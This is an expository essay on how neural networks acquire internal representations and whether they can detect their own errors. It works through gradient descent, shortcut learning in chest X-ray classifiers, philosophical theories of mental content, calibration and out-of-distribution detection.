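# How learning systems acquire representations and whether they can detect their own representational errors

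## What it means for a machine to represent something and to get it wrong

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The idea comes from philosophy, where it helps explain how a thought can be about something outside the thinker's head. Neuroscientists apply it to patterns of activity in the brain, and computer scientists to the numbers inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. These fields do not all mean the same thing by it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that the word usually covers any internal encoding of data that a model can use in machine learning, while philosophers require more than a state that happens to vary with some feature of the world.

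According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. A state that represents cats, for example, must count as wrong when someone applies it to a dog. Neural networks plainly produce wrong outputs, but it is less clear when a network's internal state is itself wrong, and even less clear whether the network can detect the error. This matters in practice because a system that cannot detect its mistake will keep acting on it until someone else notices.

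### Vehicle, content and target

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The brain state representing the cat is the vehicle. Its content is what it represents as being the case, here that a cat is slinking by, and this determines when the state would be correct. The target is what the person's visual system applies the state to on this occasion, here the paper. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between content and target.

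If a real cat had gone past, the same brain state with the same content would have been correct. Examining the brain state alone would therefore not reveal the mistake, which is much of the reason representational errors are hard to detect.

If a camera and a neural network replace the person, and the network outputs the label "cat", the vehicle is some pattern of numbers inside the network and the target is still the paper. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use the word "feature" for both the pattern inside the model and the property outside it. Distinguishing vehicle from content leaves two research problems. The first is to find which part of the network carries the content, perhaps a single neuron or a combination of many. The second is to determine whether the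 content is *cat*, *cat-shaped thing*, or something no human has a word for. Theories of content address the second problem and disagree about how to solve it.

### How a network comes to have internal states

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, describe a network as layers of artificial neurons, each of which holds a number, its activation. Every connection between neurons has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever activation passes along it. A neuron adds up the weighted activations that reach it, adds a number of its own called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

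a = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

In a neural network, input neurons hold the data, output neurons hold the answer, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. The activations of the hidden layers are the usual candidates for vehicles of representation.

Training adjusts the weights and biases. The standard method, as *Learning to Play* (2026) presents it, starts from examples that each pair an input with a desired output. A loss function turns the difference between the network's output and the desired one into a single number. Gradient descent then changes each weight and bias in the direction that lowers that number.

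One step can be worked out by hand for a network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and biases of zero. A picture of a cat is represented by an input of 1. The weight into the hidden neuron is 0.5, so its activation is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The weight from the hidden neuron to the output is 0.8, so the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The label for "cat" is 1, so the squared-error loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

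The gradient contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The output changes by 0.5, the hidden activation, for each unit of the second weight, so that weight's slope is −1.2 × 0.5 = −0.6. The first weight affects the output through the second, so its slope is −1.2 × 0.8 × 1 = −0.96. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.596 and the second from 0.8 to 0.86. When the network processes the same picture again, the hidden activation is 0.596, the output is about 0.51 and the loss is about 0.24.

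Nobody specified what the hidden neuron should respond to. Its response to this picture grew because a stronger response brought the output nearer to the label. After many such steps on many pictures, hidden neurons in early layers may come to respond to edges, and those in later layers to parts of objects, which Landau and Keren describe as typical of image classifiers. Donner and colleagues caution that a network finds patterns in data and humans perceive them as features afterwards.

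The training calculation uses the label "cat", encoded as 1, but not the animal itself. If a fox had produced the same input and an annotator had labelled it a cat, the weights would have changed by the same amounts.

### Three sources of the training signal

Human labels are the most direct source of right answers. People mark each picture, sentence or scan with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the model's output differs from that label. Labels are expensive, and Xiao and Zhu (2025) note in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the demand for labelled data grows as models become more complex.

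Self-supervised learning takes the right answers from the data instead of from annotators. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", where the right answer is "jumps" because that is the next word in the text. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The total loss is the sum over every position in the text. False sentences in the training text supply answers in the same way as true ones. Text also leaves things out, and *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a passage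 that contains a mathematical problem and its solution but not the steps between them.

In training on reward, the system produces an output or takes an action and receives a number that is higher for better results. Training aims to maximize the expected total of these numbers. The reward can depend on part of an output or, as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* allows, only on the whole, in which case it doesn't show which step went wrong. Reward has one advantage over labels and text because it can come from what happened when the system acted, such as a robot falling over or a program crashing. It can also come from a person's opinion of an answer.

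Developers commonly give one language model all three kinds of training, starting with prediction of raw text. The definition of an error differs in each: disagreement with an annotator, a low probability for the word that came next, or a poor score. None of these directly measures whether an internal state fits the thing it stands for. A network can reach the right label through an internal state that misrepresents the picture, and the loss will still be low.

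### Why carrying information is not enough

The information an internal state carries is not enough to explain what it represents, because a state can carry information about something and still misrepresent it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people looking at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At least initially, the wearer reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, even though it carries as much information about the scene as the other person's does.

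Suppose objects appear on the left and right equally often, and the visual system enters a different state for each side. Anyone who could read the state would know which side the object was on, so the state carries one bit of information. Glasses that swap left and right reverse which state goes with which side, but the state still carries one bit. Information measures how reliably states and positions go together, whatever the pairing, so it can't show that one pairing is correct and the other mistaken.

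Baker and colleagues sort the uses of "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels.

At Level 1, representations are information. An internal state counts as a representation if it depends statistically, and not by accident, on something in the world. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents excitement and every hidden layer represents the input. Much work in machine learning needs no stronger definition, but this one provides no principle for identifying misrepresentation and allows one state to represent a great many things at once.

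Level 2 requires usable information. The state must be relevant to the system's goals or have a format that some later process could read, and preferably both. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. A rat looking for food in a maze can easily register the texture of the walls, but normally has no use for it. Once a researcher assumes a goal, error becomes possible. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. At Level 1 it represents "face or socket" and is never wrong, but if the task is to find other people, it has misrepresented the socket. The weakness of Level 2 is that the researcher chooses the task, and it provides no way to settle a dispute with a colleague who chose a different one.

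Level 3 covers information that the system uses, so the state carrying it must have a causal effect on what happens next. Many states don't meet this requirement. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The usual test for use is an intervention, in which researchers change the state and check whether behaviour changes as the supposed content would predict. A misrepresentation at this level is the state that caused the mistaken action, as when a robot hand closes on empty air because some internal state had the effect that a solid object would normally have. The prism wearer is then a case of what Baker and colleagues call misuse, because the information about the object's position is intact and readable,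 and the fault is in how it guides the reach.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an imagined network that treats two different inputs as the same and so outputs the wrong label. The misrepresentation helps explain the output. But showing that a system uses a state does not establish what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at prey, yet they still argue over whether the state represents food or small moving objects.

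Baker and colleagues insist that the levels suit different projects and that Level 3 is no better than Level 1. For questions about error, this neutral ranking seems too generous to me, because only the two stricter levels allow an internal state to be wrong. The group also ran an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, asking visitors to their poster which level they use when thinking about representations and which they use when publishing. Some used a higher level in their thinking than in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to check what evidence a paper gives for calling something a "representation".

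### Who or what registers the error

In the earlier example, a camera labels crumpled paper as a cat. A person on the pavement who reads the label can tell that it is wrong because they can see the paper without relying on the network.

The training procedure can also register a mismatch. If the network classified a picture as a cat but the label was "not a cat", the loss would be high and the weights would change. But this procedure is separate from the network and only compares outputs with labels, so it can't detect wrong labels or outputs that are correct by luck. The comparison ends when training does, and a deployed classifier usually has no labels for the pictures it receives.

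A system can detect an error as it runs only if something during the run turns out differently when the representation is wrong. The prism wearer can detect the error because the hand closes on nothing, but the camera cannot, because it outputs its label and moves on to the next picture. In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard calls this kind of error system-detectable and treats its possibility as a condition on representation. He objects that rival theories describe error from an observer's position. If a frog's fly-detecting state is wrong about a pebble because of what the state evolved to do, the frog cannot consult its evolutionary history to discover the error. Even the empty hand is limited evidence, because a failed action indicates that at least one of the assumptions behind it was false, but not which one.

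A running system may also contain evidence of its own error without using it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three senses in which a system can have information. The information a system *contains* is whatever someone could in principle recover by examining its internal states. The information it *uses* affects which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when they are challenged. The information *available to its self-assessment* affects its judgments about whether those conclusions are justified. We tend to assume that the last two go together in people, but they may not in language models. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its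 answer was true scored 0.74. This gap between what the model contained and what it could report does not show that the model used the extra information. Agolli concedes that no study has yet shown a system relying on signs of its own bad reasoning that are unavailable to its self-assessment.

Detecting an error is also different from correcting it. Agolli separates the capacity to detect a difficulty from the capacities to investigate it and to revise the conclusion, and constructs an example in which going straight from detection to revision does harm. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator then warned against, and its self-assessment is correct about 920 of them. Guided by an internal signal unavailable to the self-assessment, the agent keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those rest on sound reasoning. A rule that withdrew every rejected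 conclusion would discard these 57 along with the other 44. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen, but that is enough reason to treat correction as a separate question.

What counts as an error depends on what determines a state's content, and there are three competing accounts of this. On the correspondence account, a state's content comes from its reliable relation to something in the world. On the functional account, also called teleosemantics, content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected the state to do. On Bickhard's interactive account, content is what a system anticipates it can do, and acting can show that the anticipation is false.

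Four questions then apply to any learning system, whether it reads X-rays or operates software on someone's behalf:

1. What signal shaped the internal state?
2. What does the state represent, and on which theory of content?
3. Who or what can detect that it is wrong: an observer, the training procedure, or the system while it runs?
4. Does detection lead to correction?

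## An X-ray classifier that learned to recognise the hospital

A classifier for chest X-rays is a simple first case, because labels are its only training signal and it does nothing after giving its answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained such classifiers and then tested them on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training. The classifiers' scores are now outdated, but in 2026 researchers are still studying the fault that the paper reported.

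The images came from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a positive label, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients.

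The labels came from radiologists' written reports, which people read for Indiana and software processed for the other two systems. The Mount Sinai software was more liberal than the other program because it counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues took a network with about seven million adjustable numbers, already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on X-rays labelled for nine findings, including pneumonia. For testing, they held back a fifth of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai and all the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

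| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The extra training data did not make the network in the bottom row better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, despite its score of 0.931 on the pooled images. It scored 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, about the same as a network trained and tested on images from one hospital. As a check, Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled images by hospital alone, placing every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignoring what the X-rays showed. That ranking had an AUC of 0.861.

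### A score that reads only the hospital

An invented example shows where such a number comes from. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 images, with pneumonia in 300 of A's and 20 of B's. A classifier scores every image from A at 0.30 and every image from B at 0.02.

To find the AUC, pair each of the 320 sick patients with each of the 1,680 healthy ones, which makes 537,600 pairs. In 294,000 of them (300 × 980) the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In 14,000 (20 × 700) it ranks them the wrong way round. In the remaining 229,600 both patients are at the same hospital and have the same score, and each tie counts as half:

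AUC = (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. The classifier knows nothing about anybody's lungs.

Training still favours this score. Zech and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, the same negative logarithm used to score a language model's next-word predictions. A classifier that ignored the images and gave every patient the overall rate of 0.16 would have an average loss of about 0.44. Giving patients 0.30 at A and 0.02 at B lowers the loss to about 0.35. So if the images contain some mark of where they came from, gradient descent strengthens the weights that help to separate the two hospitals.

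X-rays contain plenty of information about the hospital where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

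This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Zech and colleagues found better evidence of use by changing the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but 0.641 at Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it scored 0.849 at those hospitals and 0.683 at Indiana. The better the hospital predicted the label, the higher the network scored on new images from the training hospitals, but its score at Indiana did not rise.

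Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise. The network trained on the natural mixture of both hospitals' data did better on Indiana's X-rays than the networks trained on one hospital, which suggests that it had learned something about lungs as well as hospitals. Its internal states probably represented both. The invented classifier is easier to reason about because it recognises only the hospital.

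### Shortcuts in later work

Researchers call this kind of fault shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as reliance on correlations that help prediction in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcuts other than metal tokens, including the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and the ink that surgeons draw on skin before removing a mole. Networks can also pick up cues that people don't see in the images, and a patient's age, sex or race can act as an unintended predictor of disease.

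Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show the drain. A network that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung will do well on these images but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues pointed out that testing at another hospital may not reveal this fault, because other hospitals use the same drains.

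Training one network to report many findings at once is another source of shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that such a network can use one finding as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it. It tests for this by editing real X-rays with an image generator. For example, if adding an enlarged heart to an X-ray raised the score for fluid around the lungs, the network would be using the heart as evidence of fluid. The results indicated that leading multi-finding models may use such shortcuts. The 2018 networks also learned nine findings together, so they could have had this fault as well as their sensitivity to hospitals.

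*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) extends the search for shortcuts to MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Researchers can use probes to find a shortcut feature in a model's activations, then edit the image, as in *RoentMod*, to test whether the feature changes the diagnosis.

### Does the hidden state mean pneumonia or the hospital?

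Suppose the invented classifier has one hidden neuron that is active only for images that look like hospital A's, and its activity raises the pneumonia score. When it is active for a healthy patient at A, it is natural to say that the network has wrongly represented the patient as having pneumonia. We could also say that the network has correctly represented the image as coming from A, and that the later layers use this information wrongly.

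The simplest correspondence account is the crude causal theory, which says that a state represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory's main fault with Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If small foxes can cause her belief, then the theory implies that its content is "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a true belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins statements with "or".

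Fodor's best-known example is a frog that snaps at both flies and pellets. Something in its visual system becomes active for both, so on the crude causal theory its content is "fly or pellet" and the frog is never wrong. On the same theory, the hidden neuron in the classifier means "pneumonia, or anything that looks like an image from hospital A". A forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises the same problem for research into the insides of neural networks. If a network sometimes mistakes cows at night for horses, a researcher who looks for an activation pattern that occurs when and only when a horse is present will either miss the network's horse representation or find it and conclude that it means "horse or cow at night".

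#### Dretske: the function of indicating

In Fred Dretske's informational account, a state indicates a condition if the condition obtains and, given the state and normal background circumstances, its probability is 1. Smoke indicates fire in this sense. Indication can't be false, since without a fire the smoke would not have indicated one. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something. A representation can be wrong because a state can fail to perform its function.

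Learning can supply the function. In Stich's summary, conditioning gives an internal state control over a movement because the state indicates some feature, and indicating that feature then becomes the state's function. Something similar happens when gradient descent strengthens a hidden neuron's effect on the output. But if the definition is applied strictly to the invented classifier, the neuron indicates the hospital rather than pneumonia. Every training image that activates the neuron came from A, but only 30% are of patients with pneumonia. The neuron therefore makes no error about the healthy patients at A.

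Dretske worried about a similar case in nature. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them along the Earth's magnetic field, down to mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. If the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly.

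In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then the state could not stand for any fixed list of nearer signals. Philosophers dispute whether this works. The X-ray networks do learn to use several signals, including the token, the corners of the picture and the texture left by the scanner, but these all indicate the hospital, so learning more signals of this kind would weaken the case that the networks represent *pneumonia*.

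Fodor also made an older objection to letting training decide content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, it concerns a student who has learned to produce a certain mental state on seeing dogs and, just after the last lesson, produces it on seeing a fox. The fox would have caused the same state if it had appeared during the lessons, so the student may have learned "dog or fox". Ruling this out requires saying that the teacher meant *dog*, but then the content comes from the teacher's thoughts, which the theory was supposed to avoid relying on.

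Labels give a partial answer. If a fox had appeared in training with the label "not a dog", the weights would have changed, regardless of what anyone intended. But the content then depends on the labels. For many of the Mount Sinai images, a positive label meant that a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. An X-ray alone also can't establish the disease, since the diagnosis depends partly on the patient's symptoms.

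#### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does without functions. On his account a state means *cat* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because cats do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a fact about how the state developed.

Foxes cause Joan's cat state because they look like cats. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop causing it too. But if foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because Joan had learned to spot the tail, cats would still cause it. Foxes' ability to cause the state depends on cats' ability to cause it, but not the reverse, so the state means *cat* and Joan is wrong about the fox.

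In the invented classifier, the dependence suggests that the neuron represents the hospital. Images of sick patients at A activate the neuron only because images from A do. If the neuron stopped responding to the hospital's marks, images of sick patients there would no longer activate it. If everyone at A recovered, images from A would still have the marks and would still activate it.

The third condition excludes history, so someone who holds that the state means *pneumonia* cannot appeal to the fact that the marks only acquired their influence because positive labels were common at A. Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor needed this exclusion. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but nobody thinks their salivation means food. In a mixed network, lung damage and hospital marks can each raise the score without the other. Neither depends on the other, so the state has no content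 under Fodor's conditions.

The account has another problem. If a creature can't tell two things apart, any change that stops one from causing the state also stops the other, so the dependence runs both ways. This would apply to the frog if flies and pellets look exactly alike to it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also objected that an electrode could trigger a brain state whether or not cats can trigger it. Researchers can actually do the equivalent in an artificial network by writing any number directly into a neuron.

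### What did training select the state to do?

Functional accounts answer the disjunction problem by appealing to history. On the usual view, a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved earlier hearts for pumping it, not for the thumping noise they also made. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a state selected for representing flies can misrepresent a pellet as a fly.

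Several functional theorists hold that learning can create functions, and Justin Garson holds that any process that keeps some items and discards others can do so. On this broader view, training could create functions too, even though gradient descent does not breed networks and so is not natural selection. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* concludes that researchers would need to study what training optimised an activation pattern for, as well as when the pattern occurs.

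For Ruth Millikan, a representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. Its content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the usual way on the occasions that led selection to preserve the consumer. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it did when the visual state coincided with food. The state therefore means *frog food*, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The coincidence need not have been reliable, only frequent enough to be useful. A beaver's tail splash can mean *danger* even if many splashes are false alarms.

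In the invented classifier, the consumer is the later layers, whose function is to produce outputs that match the labels. The neuron helped them when it was active for images with a positive label, which happened in only 300 of 1,000 cases but was enough to lower the loss. The neuron's content is then *pneumonia*, or more exactly *positive label*, and it misrepresents 700 patients at A.

Karen Neander, by contrast, holds that a sensory state represents what the system was selected for responding to, and that a system can only have been selected for a sensitivity it had. Frogs' eyes respond to small, dark, moving things and not to nutritional value, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. It is accurate even when that thing is a pellet. The frog would be in error if it snapped at a large looming object, as frogs with certain brain injuries do. On her theory, because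 the invented classifier is not sensitive to pneumonia, its neuron represents the marks of hospital A and is right about all 1,000 images.

Neander adds a clause so that the content is the object and not the light that enters the eye. The clause selects the object because a system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. It does not make *pneumonia* the content here because, unlike light from a fly, which is a stage in the causal chain from the fly to the frog's brain, a metal token is not a stage in any causal chain from an infected lung to the image.

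Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu, whose situation is much like the classifier's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state means that there are no snorf about, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a pack of them if someone planted a red flag there. Pietroski thought this absurd, but Millikan accepted it and replied that what a state represents can differ from what triggers it. The same dispute arises over the classifier, with the metal token in place of red and pneumonia in place of safety from snorf.

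Nicholas Shea's theory has three requirements: a system that produces some outcome across varied inputs and circumstances, a process such as learning that has stabilised the outcome, and internal components whose relations to the world help to bring it about. If the outcome is a correct label, the hospital-reading neuron contributes through its correlation with pneumonia across A and B. That might support *pneumonia* as its content. But the neuron contributes nothing within either hospital alone, or at any new hospital where the correlation fails. Shea also allows functions to come from design, in which case the developers' aim would make the content *pneumonia*. The content would then again depend on what a person had in mind, which is the problem Fodor identified.

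*Pneumonia* and *hospital A* are not the only candidates for what the neuron represents. Cross-entropy loss falls as the output approaches the true frequency of positive labels, so one could hold that training selected the neuron for signalling a 30% chance of pneumonia. That signal would be accurate for the patients at A as a group.

The number of errors depends on which content we attribute to the neuron. The table below shows the errors for 1,000 images at A and 1,000 at a new hospital, C, which uses the same scanners and tokens as A but has only 20 pneumonia cases. The neuron is active for all 2,000 images.

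| Content of the active neuron | Errors at A | Errors at C |
|---|---|---|
| This patient has pneumonia | 700 | 980 |
| This image comes from hospital A | 0 | 1,000 |
| Whatever makes the neuron active is present | 0 | 0 |

Training history can settle more about what a state represents than natural history can. Fodor argued that if every fly in a frog's pond were a small dark moving thing and vice versa, selection could not distinguish between them. In the X-ray data, the hospital and the disease do not coincide in 720 of the 2,000 images, and researchers can retrain the network with different proportions to see what the state depended on. Zech and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their balanced sets, but biologists can't rerun the evolution of frogs. Even so, Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the training and still disagree about the content, because they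 disagree about whether it is determined by the mark that the network responds to or by the disease that made responding useful.

Some philosophers find this tolerable. Daniel Dennett thought that the frog's state has no precise content, and others compare the remaining uncertainty to ordinary vagueness. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, however, reports that the problem has encouraged the idea that the whole project may be doomed. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor functional accounts pick out contents as precise as those we ordinarily attribute to minds. Her view seems right for the X-ray classifier. Doctors can still call its output wrong because they judge it by whether the patient has pneumonia, but that doesn't show that the hidden state had pneumonia as its content.

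### Can the network notice?

The network's diagnosis and its apparent confidence come from the same hidden activations. A function called a sigmoid converts the final total into a number between 0 and 1, which users can read as the probability of pneumonia. A score near 0.5 suggests uncertainty, while a score near 0 or 1 suggests confidence. If a metal token pushes the score towards the wrong diagnosis, it also changes how confident that diagnosis appears.

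Whether to trust the score depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 images a score of 0.8. If 80 of the patients have pneumonia, it is well calibrated at that score. If only 50 do, it is overconfident by 0.3.

The invented classifier is perfectly calibrated on its training data. It gives 1,000 images from hospital A a score of 0.30, and 300 of those patients are sick; it gives another 1,000 a score of 0.02, and 20 are sick. A system can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if it can't tell one patient at A from another. At hospital C, nothing inside the network differs from hospital A, and the classifier again gives everyone 0.30. It predicts 300 cases where there are 20, so the gap between confidence and frequency rises from 0 to 0.28.

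Zech and colleagues found the same problem in their real networks. On a plot of the observed rate of disease against the predicted probability, perfect calibration gives a line with a slope of 1. Their slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. This kind of problem also affects screening. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, and 77% of those from Indiana. The researchers could measure the slopes and the false positive rates only because they had the labels.

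#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard, called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to identify images unlike those in the training data so that a person can look at them instead. A simple detector flags images on which the classifier's confidence is low. Others measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images.

There are mathematical limits on what such detectors can learn. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) analyses the problem using probably approximately correct learning, a theory of whether a method will come close to the best achievable error given enough examples. Fang derives a condition that any learnable case must meet and proves that in several settings no method can succeed.

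Suppose a kind of X-ray never appeared in training. It might be a rare but ordinary image from hospital A, which the detector should accept, or an image from a machine the network can't handle, which the detector should reject. The training images are identical in both cases, so whatever rule the detector learns from them will be wrong in one of the two.

The theorems depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, and Fang also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider existing theory too pessimistic about a technique that they say "works reasonably well in practice". Part of the pessimism comes from requiring the same number of training examples to suffice for every case. If harder cases may require more examples, several of the impossibility results turn into positive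 ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri give learning algorithms for every case they show to be learnable.

But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the shortcut, because the network can misread familiar images. A healthy patient at hospital A produces a familiar image, and so does a patient at hospital C, where the scanners and tokens are the same. The detector would be more likely to flag images from Indiana, which Zech and colleagues' hospital-naming network recognised 96% of the time. Yet the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals ranked patients at Indiana about as well as patients within its home hospitals, so an unfamiliar image does not always lead to an error.

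#### Why nothing raises an alarm

The loss can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut makes predictions worse, and this one made the loss fall. Zech and colleagues took the standard precaution of checking the model on separate patients during training and stopping when it no longer improved. But those patients came from the same hospitals, so the shortcut worked for them as well. The final test would also have missed the shortcut if it had used only pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai.

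People noticed the problem by looking at each hospital separately, trying a third one and varying the rates of disease, which were comparisons the network could not make. Correction also has to come from outside the network. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, balancing the rates removed most of the gap between the home and Indiana scores, but it also made the home score much lower. *RoentMod* proposes using its edited X-rays to correct shortcuts as well as find them. Both methods require someone to suspect the particular shortcut first and then retrain the network.

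Fodor saw a similar limit in frogs. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski quote his remark that he and Macbeth both make mistakes but can recover from them, whereas a frog has no way at all of telling flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski treat the ability to detect an error as evidence about what a state represents, a weaker claim than Bickhard's. They also describe a more capable kind of system, which checks its internal model against several sources of feedback and revises the model when these disagree. The X-ray classifier processes one image in a single pass. It doesn't receive the laboratory result or the next day's X-ray, so it can't check its answer against what happens to the patient.

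## Bickhard's design for a system that can find its own representations false

The X-ray classifier could not detect its mistakes because it received no feedback after giving a score. Bickhard holds that such a system has no representations of its own, regardless of what an engineer can read from its activations. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he sketches a machine that would have representations of its own.

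### From a final state to a claim about the world

The machine has a subsystem, which Bickhard calls a differentiator, that interacts with its environment and ends in one of two internal states, A or B. The final state depends on both how the differentiator works and the environment it interacts with, so the differentiator sorts environments into two classes.

For example, a hypothetical robot works at night in a dark corridor and has to open doors into lit rooms. Its differentiator pushes gently on whatever is ahead and ends in state A if the object moves by a centimetre, or in state B if it doesn't.

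Nothing inside the robot makes A mean "a door that opens away from the robot", though an engineer might read it that way. A curtain, a stack of empty boxes and a door on a chain would all produce A too. A also cannot be wrong on its own, because an environment only has to produce A to count as A-type. Bickhard concludes that a final state makes contact with the environment but has no content about it.

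A state's content comes from what the machine does next. In Bickhard's example, while goal G202 is active, state A makes the machine run strategy S27 and state B makes it run S433. (The numbers are arbitrary.) Suppose the robot's G202 stays active until its light sensor gives a bright reading. S27 is to push hard, S433 is to pull the handle, and either strategy finishes when the load on the motor drops.

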